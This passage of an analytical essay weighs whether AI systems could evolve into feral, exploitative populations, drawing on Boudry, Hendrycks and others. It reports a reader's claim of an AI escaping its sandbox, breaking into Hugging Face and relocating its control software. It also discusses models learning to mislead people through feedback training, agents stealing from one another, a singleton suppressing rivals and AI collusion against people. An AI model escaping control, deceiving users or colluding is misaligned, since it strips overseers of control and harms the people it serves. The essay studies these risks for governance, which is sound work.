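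Rare failures are even harder to select against. Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would fail about 300 times a day if people used it a million times a day.

Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. That is true, but a breeder's mistake affected one litter at a time, whereas a fault in a model is present in every copy.

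Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems to kill, just as some people breed dogs to fight. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without supervision and competed for many generations could gravely endanger society. Boudry thinks some systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them.

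One reader of Boudry's essay argued in a comment that this boundary had already begun to collapse. By the reader's account, a system running on OpenAI models escaped from its sandbox, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts published models, and kept moving its control software between public services over a weekend. If so, developers had lost control of what the system did, which is a step towards becoming feral. The reader mentions no line of descendants with inherited differences for selection to act on.

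Even if a system escaped with the ability to vary, it would take time to evolve. Müller and colleagues warned of a "Wuhan moment", but Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with hundreds of millions of years of selection in wild animals. Müller and colleagues replied that they had instead meant that people knew the routes by which new diseases arise and could have regulated those routes better.

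Boudry's objection still matters for how fast feral AI would become dangerous. He expects that creating AI with drives of its own would take millions of rounds of selection. Hendrycks replies, in effect, that the number of generations matters rather than the number of years, and that several AI generations could fit into a few minutes.

Copying may take minutes, but selection can act only after some copies have had time to do better than others. If agents take 14 days to earn the money for an offspring, the limit in Spore.fun, they go through about 26 generations a year. At one generation an hour, a thousand generations would take six weeks and a million 114 years. Useful adaptations can appear much sooner. Hintze's tiny models became accurate copiers in 16 generations, and agents that rewrite their own code do not have to wait for helpful copying errors.

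Boudry and Friederich think it plausible that intelligent AI systems might also plan their own evolution, and point out that such evolution would not be blind. The danger would then depend on what the systems were trying to achieve, which theories of natural selection cannot predict.

### When exploitation pays

Boudry and Friederich use the history of aviation to show that competition can make a technology safer. Passengers choose airlines they trust not to crash, and airlines compete on their safety records. Nuclear power also became safer, under strict regulation.

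Both cases depend on people noticing the harm and knowing whom to blame. A plane crash is public, and the airline pays for it. A customer might never learn that an AI agent had misled them, and if it cheated someone else, the customer might profit. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI's wide range of uses and its opacity make it harder to regulate than aircraft. They see no reason why either property should favour selfishness. But both properties make exploitation harder to notice, and so more likely to spread.

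Boudry also denies that language models deceive anyone in the biological sense, because a model's future does not depend on whether it deceives people, whereas a moth whose wings imitate something else has more offspring as a result. He quotes Drexler, who has also written about AI and evolution, as saying that selection in machine learning works on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems struggling to survive.

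This describes a model that does not change after release. But developers also train models on people's judgements of their answers, and Hendrycks argues that this rewards a model for saying what people believe, even when they are wrong. The next version can then inherit the tendency to mislead without any motive behind it. Boudry replies that companies also retrain models when they discover deception. Both can happen, and which has more effect again depends on how much deception people notice.

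Hendrycks's argument is mainly about AI that exploits people, but an ecology of parasites and predators would also need AI systems to exploit each other. The experiments suggest they would under some conditions. Exploitation evolved when the rules let programs gain by it, and changing the rules could make it rare, as with theft among the Z80 programs. AI agents have plenty to steal from each other, including money, passwords and access to models. Whether theft is worthwhile would depend on security and on how often thieves get caught.

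### Would hosts and prey survive?

Boudry expects that even feral AI would lead to a long arms race without a winner, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey.

The experiments produced both coexistence and extinction. Tierra's parasite 0045aaa persisted alongside its host, and RNA hosts and parasites coexisted in droplets. But parasites wiped out Stringmol's well-mixed populations, and 12 of its 20 populations on a grid also died out. In Tierra, hyper-parasites eliminated the parasites they exploited.

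The eight Stringmol populations that survived would, on their own, suggest that parasites do not destroy their hosts. Observations of nature have the same bias, since a parasite that wiped out its only host has usually died out too. Boudry's rule may therefore describe pairs that have already lasted a long time, and it is less reliable for predicting what happens when a new parasite meets a host with no defences.

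The rule also works best for exploiters that depend on one kind of victim. As the victims become scarce, the exploiter declines and the victims can recover. This protection disappears if the exploiter can survive without them. The chytrid fungus infects hundreds of species of amphibian and has wiped out dozens of them, partly because hardier species keep it in circulation. In the model of space probes by Chen and colleagues, predators that could also use raw materials drove their prey extinct.

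Boudry acknowledges one exception in our ancestors, who helped drive several large animals to extinction in the late Pleistocene. Those hunters had other food. He thinks feral AI would be in a different position because it would have to compete with domesticated AI that works for people.

Whether people would have the protection of a host depends on how much the AI needed them. A replicator that relied on people to make chips and run power stations would harm itself by killing them. One that could keep itself going without people, while competing with them for electricity, would gain from their absence, so dependence on them would not limit the harm it did.

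Survival is also a low standard. Forgan's simulated predators left many prey alive, but only a small fraction of what the available resources could support. AI parasites that took most of the world's processor time without destroying anything would fit Boudry's rule, but people might still find the result intolerable.

Boudry's comparison with computer viruses is not much more reassuring, because he and Friederich also list most of them as replicators with no source of variation. Decades without a disaster from viruses are good evidence that people can control programs that copy themselves exactly, but weak evidence that they can control programs that evolve. Some viruses change their own code, but people designed them to do so.

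Because of this uncertainty, Müller and colleagues argue that governments should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry answers that precaution can also do harm. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led people to burn more fossil fuel, whose pollution killed tens of thousands. He accepts, however, that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment.

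This disagreement matters little in the most dangerous case, because both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. It matters more for licensing, audits and limits on modifying published models, which would also burden people who mean no harm.

### The premise that carries the most weight

The argument depends most on the claim that the environment, not people, determines which systems leave copies. AI systems already vary and compete, but so do varieties of wheat, which do not threaten their growers. As long as people control copying, they can stop copying any system they find exploitative. If they lose that control, exploitation becomes much harder to prevent, and attempts to eliminate the escaped systems favour those that evade elimination.

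Both sides of the PNAS exchange largely accept this. Boudry thinks AI remains under human control, while Müller and colleagues think humans are getting close to losing that control. The evidence so far supports Boudry about the present, since no self-copying AI system is known to have evolved outside human supervision. But his argument is less reassuring about the future, because people could keep control over copying and still fail to notice what they are selecting for.

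Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to tell when AI is approaching the ecosystem scenario. They would assess whether a system:

- can copy itself or start new instances on its own;
- passes on lasting changes in its prompts, memories, tools or code;
- can produce variations, for instance by rewriting or retraining itself;
- faces selection, whether from tests, markets or the need to survive;
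- can act on its surroundings through web browsers, cloud services or robots.

Each of these is common or harmless by itself, but a system with all five could start a lineage. Spore.fun's agents came close, although the platform's code copied them and its developers kept a kill switch. The prompts in the simulated arithmetic market varied and faced selection, but the agents could not act outside the market.

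Rana and Singh also want developers to record the ancestry of prompts, adapters and merged models. They would bar developers from releasing any system that could acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and would require each agent to carry a signature that its developer could revoke. These rules are sensible, but most of them are prohibitions rather than measurements. A numerical threshold could apply, for example, to the average number of copies an agent leaves before somebody shuts it down, and Crawley and Tanaka's growth equation provides one.

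Such rules would mainly affect developers who follow them. Someone who wanted to release a self-copying agent would not keep a record of its ancestors. Regulators could still use the assessment to see which published systems would be easiest to misuse.

### One dominant system

One AI system might prevent an ecology from forming by eliminating all its competitors. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an AI that improves itself so quickly that it gains a decisive lead and can stop any rival from catching up. He calls a world with a single decision-making agency at the top a singleton.

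A singleton could be extremely dangerous, but Boudry and Friederich note that blind selection would not be the main concern. Hendrycks thinks many AI systems are more likely than one, because people already use many, their abilities are improving gradually, and several systems can work in parallel.

A singleton would probably run many copies of itself, and an ecology could develop among them if they varied and competed for its resources. Hendrycks describes similar conflicts inside organisms. Gut bacteria help people digest food, but they can multiply out of control after antibiotics kill their competitors. A singleton could reduce this risk by keeping its copies identical and correcting errors, as Drexler proposed for nanomachines.

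### Rules that make predation unprofitable

AI systems could also compete without preying on each other. In *Comparative Ecology* (1988), the computer scientist Mark Miller and Drexler compared biological ecosystems with markets. Animals can take each other's bodies by force, so predation is common in food webs. Where property is secure, businesses mostly get resources by offering something in return, so most of their relations benefit both sides.

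Miller and Drexler argued that computer systems could follow the market's rules. Programs could not inspect or change each other without permission, and would pay each other for processor time, storage and services. Programs could still fail, but could not profit by breaking into others. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, this would reduce the predators' kill rate a to zero, and any population that lived only by predation would die out.

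Current computers only partly meet this standard, since models have broken into other machines. Secure property also would not prevent every kind of exploitation. Spore.fun's snipers harmed new agents by buying their tokens rather than stealing them, and a program could persuade customers to pay for something worthless.

Somebody must also enforce the rules. Hendrycks suggests an "AI Leviathan", a group of AI systems that cooperate, with human help, to restrain any system that exploits others. He concedes that the group would fail if one member became stronger than all the others combined, and that the result would be catastrophic if the members colluded against people. He also expects selection to work against any arrangement that keeps the group dependent on humans, because humans may have little to offer advanced AI.

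### Humans and AI as one evolving unit

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that humans and AI could become so dependent on each other that selection acts on the combination (quoted in Complexity Digest, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, 2025). The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* compares this to the origin of complex cells, when two independent microbes merged.

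According to Rainey's earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, this would require people and their AI devices to affect each other's reproductive success and keep changing in response to each other. Parents would also have to pass on the results, which they could do by copying the contents of their own devices to their children's.

Inheritance of this kind could discourage exploitation, because an AI that could reach the next generation only through its user's children would spread less if it harmed the family. In the protocell model, useless genes that harmed their own cell had practically vanished after about 16 generations. But 16 human generations would take more than 400 years, and AI changes much faster than that.

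The protection would also disappear if AI could move freely between families, as it does now. Companies offer the same assistant to millions of people and replace it when they choose, so it can spread whether or not it benefits the families who use it. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* explains that human–AI combinations would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation before selection could act on them as units. Brooks agrees that such a union would be a major evolutionary transition, but does not think current trends in AI are evidence that one has begun.
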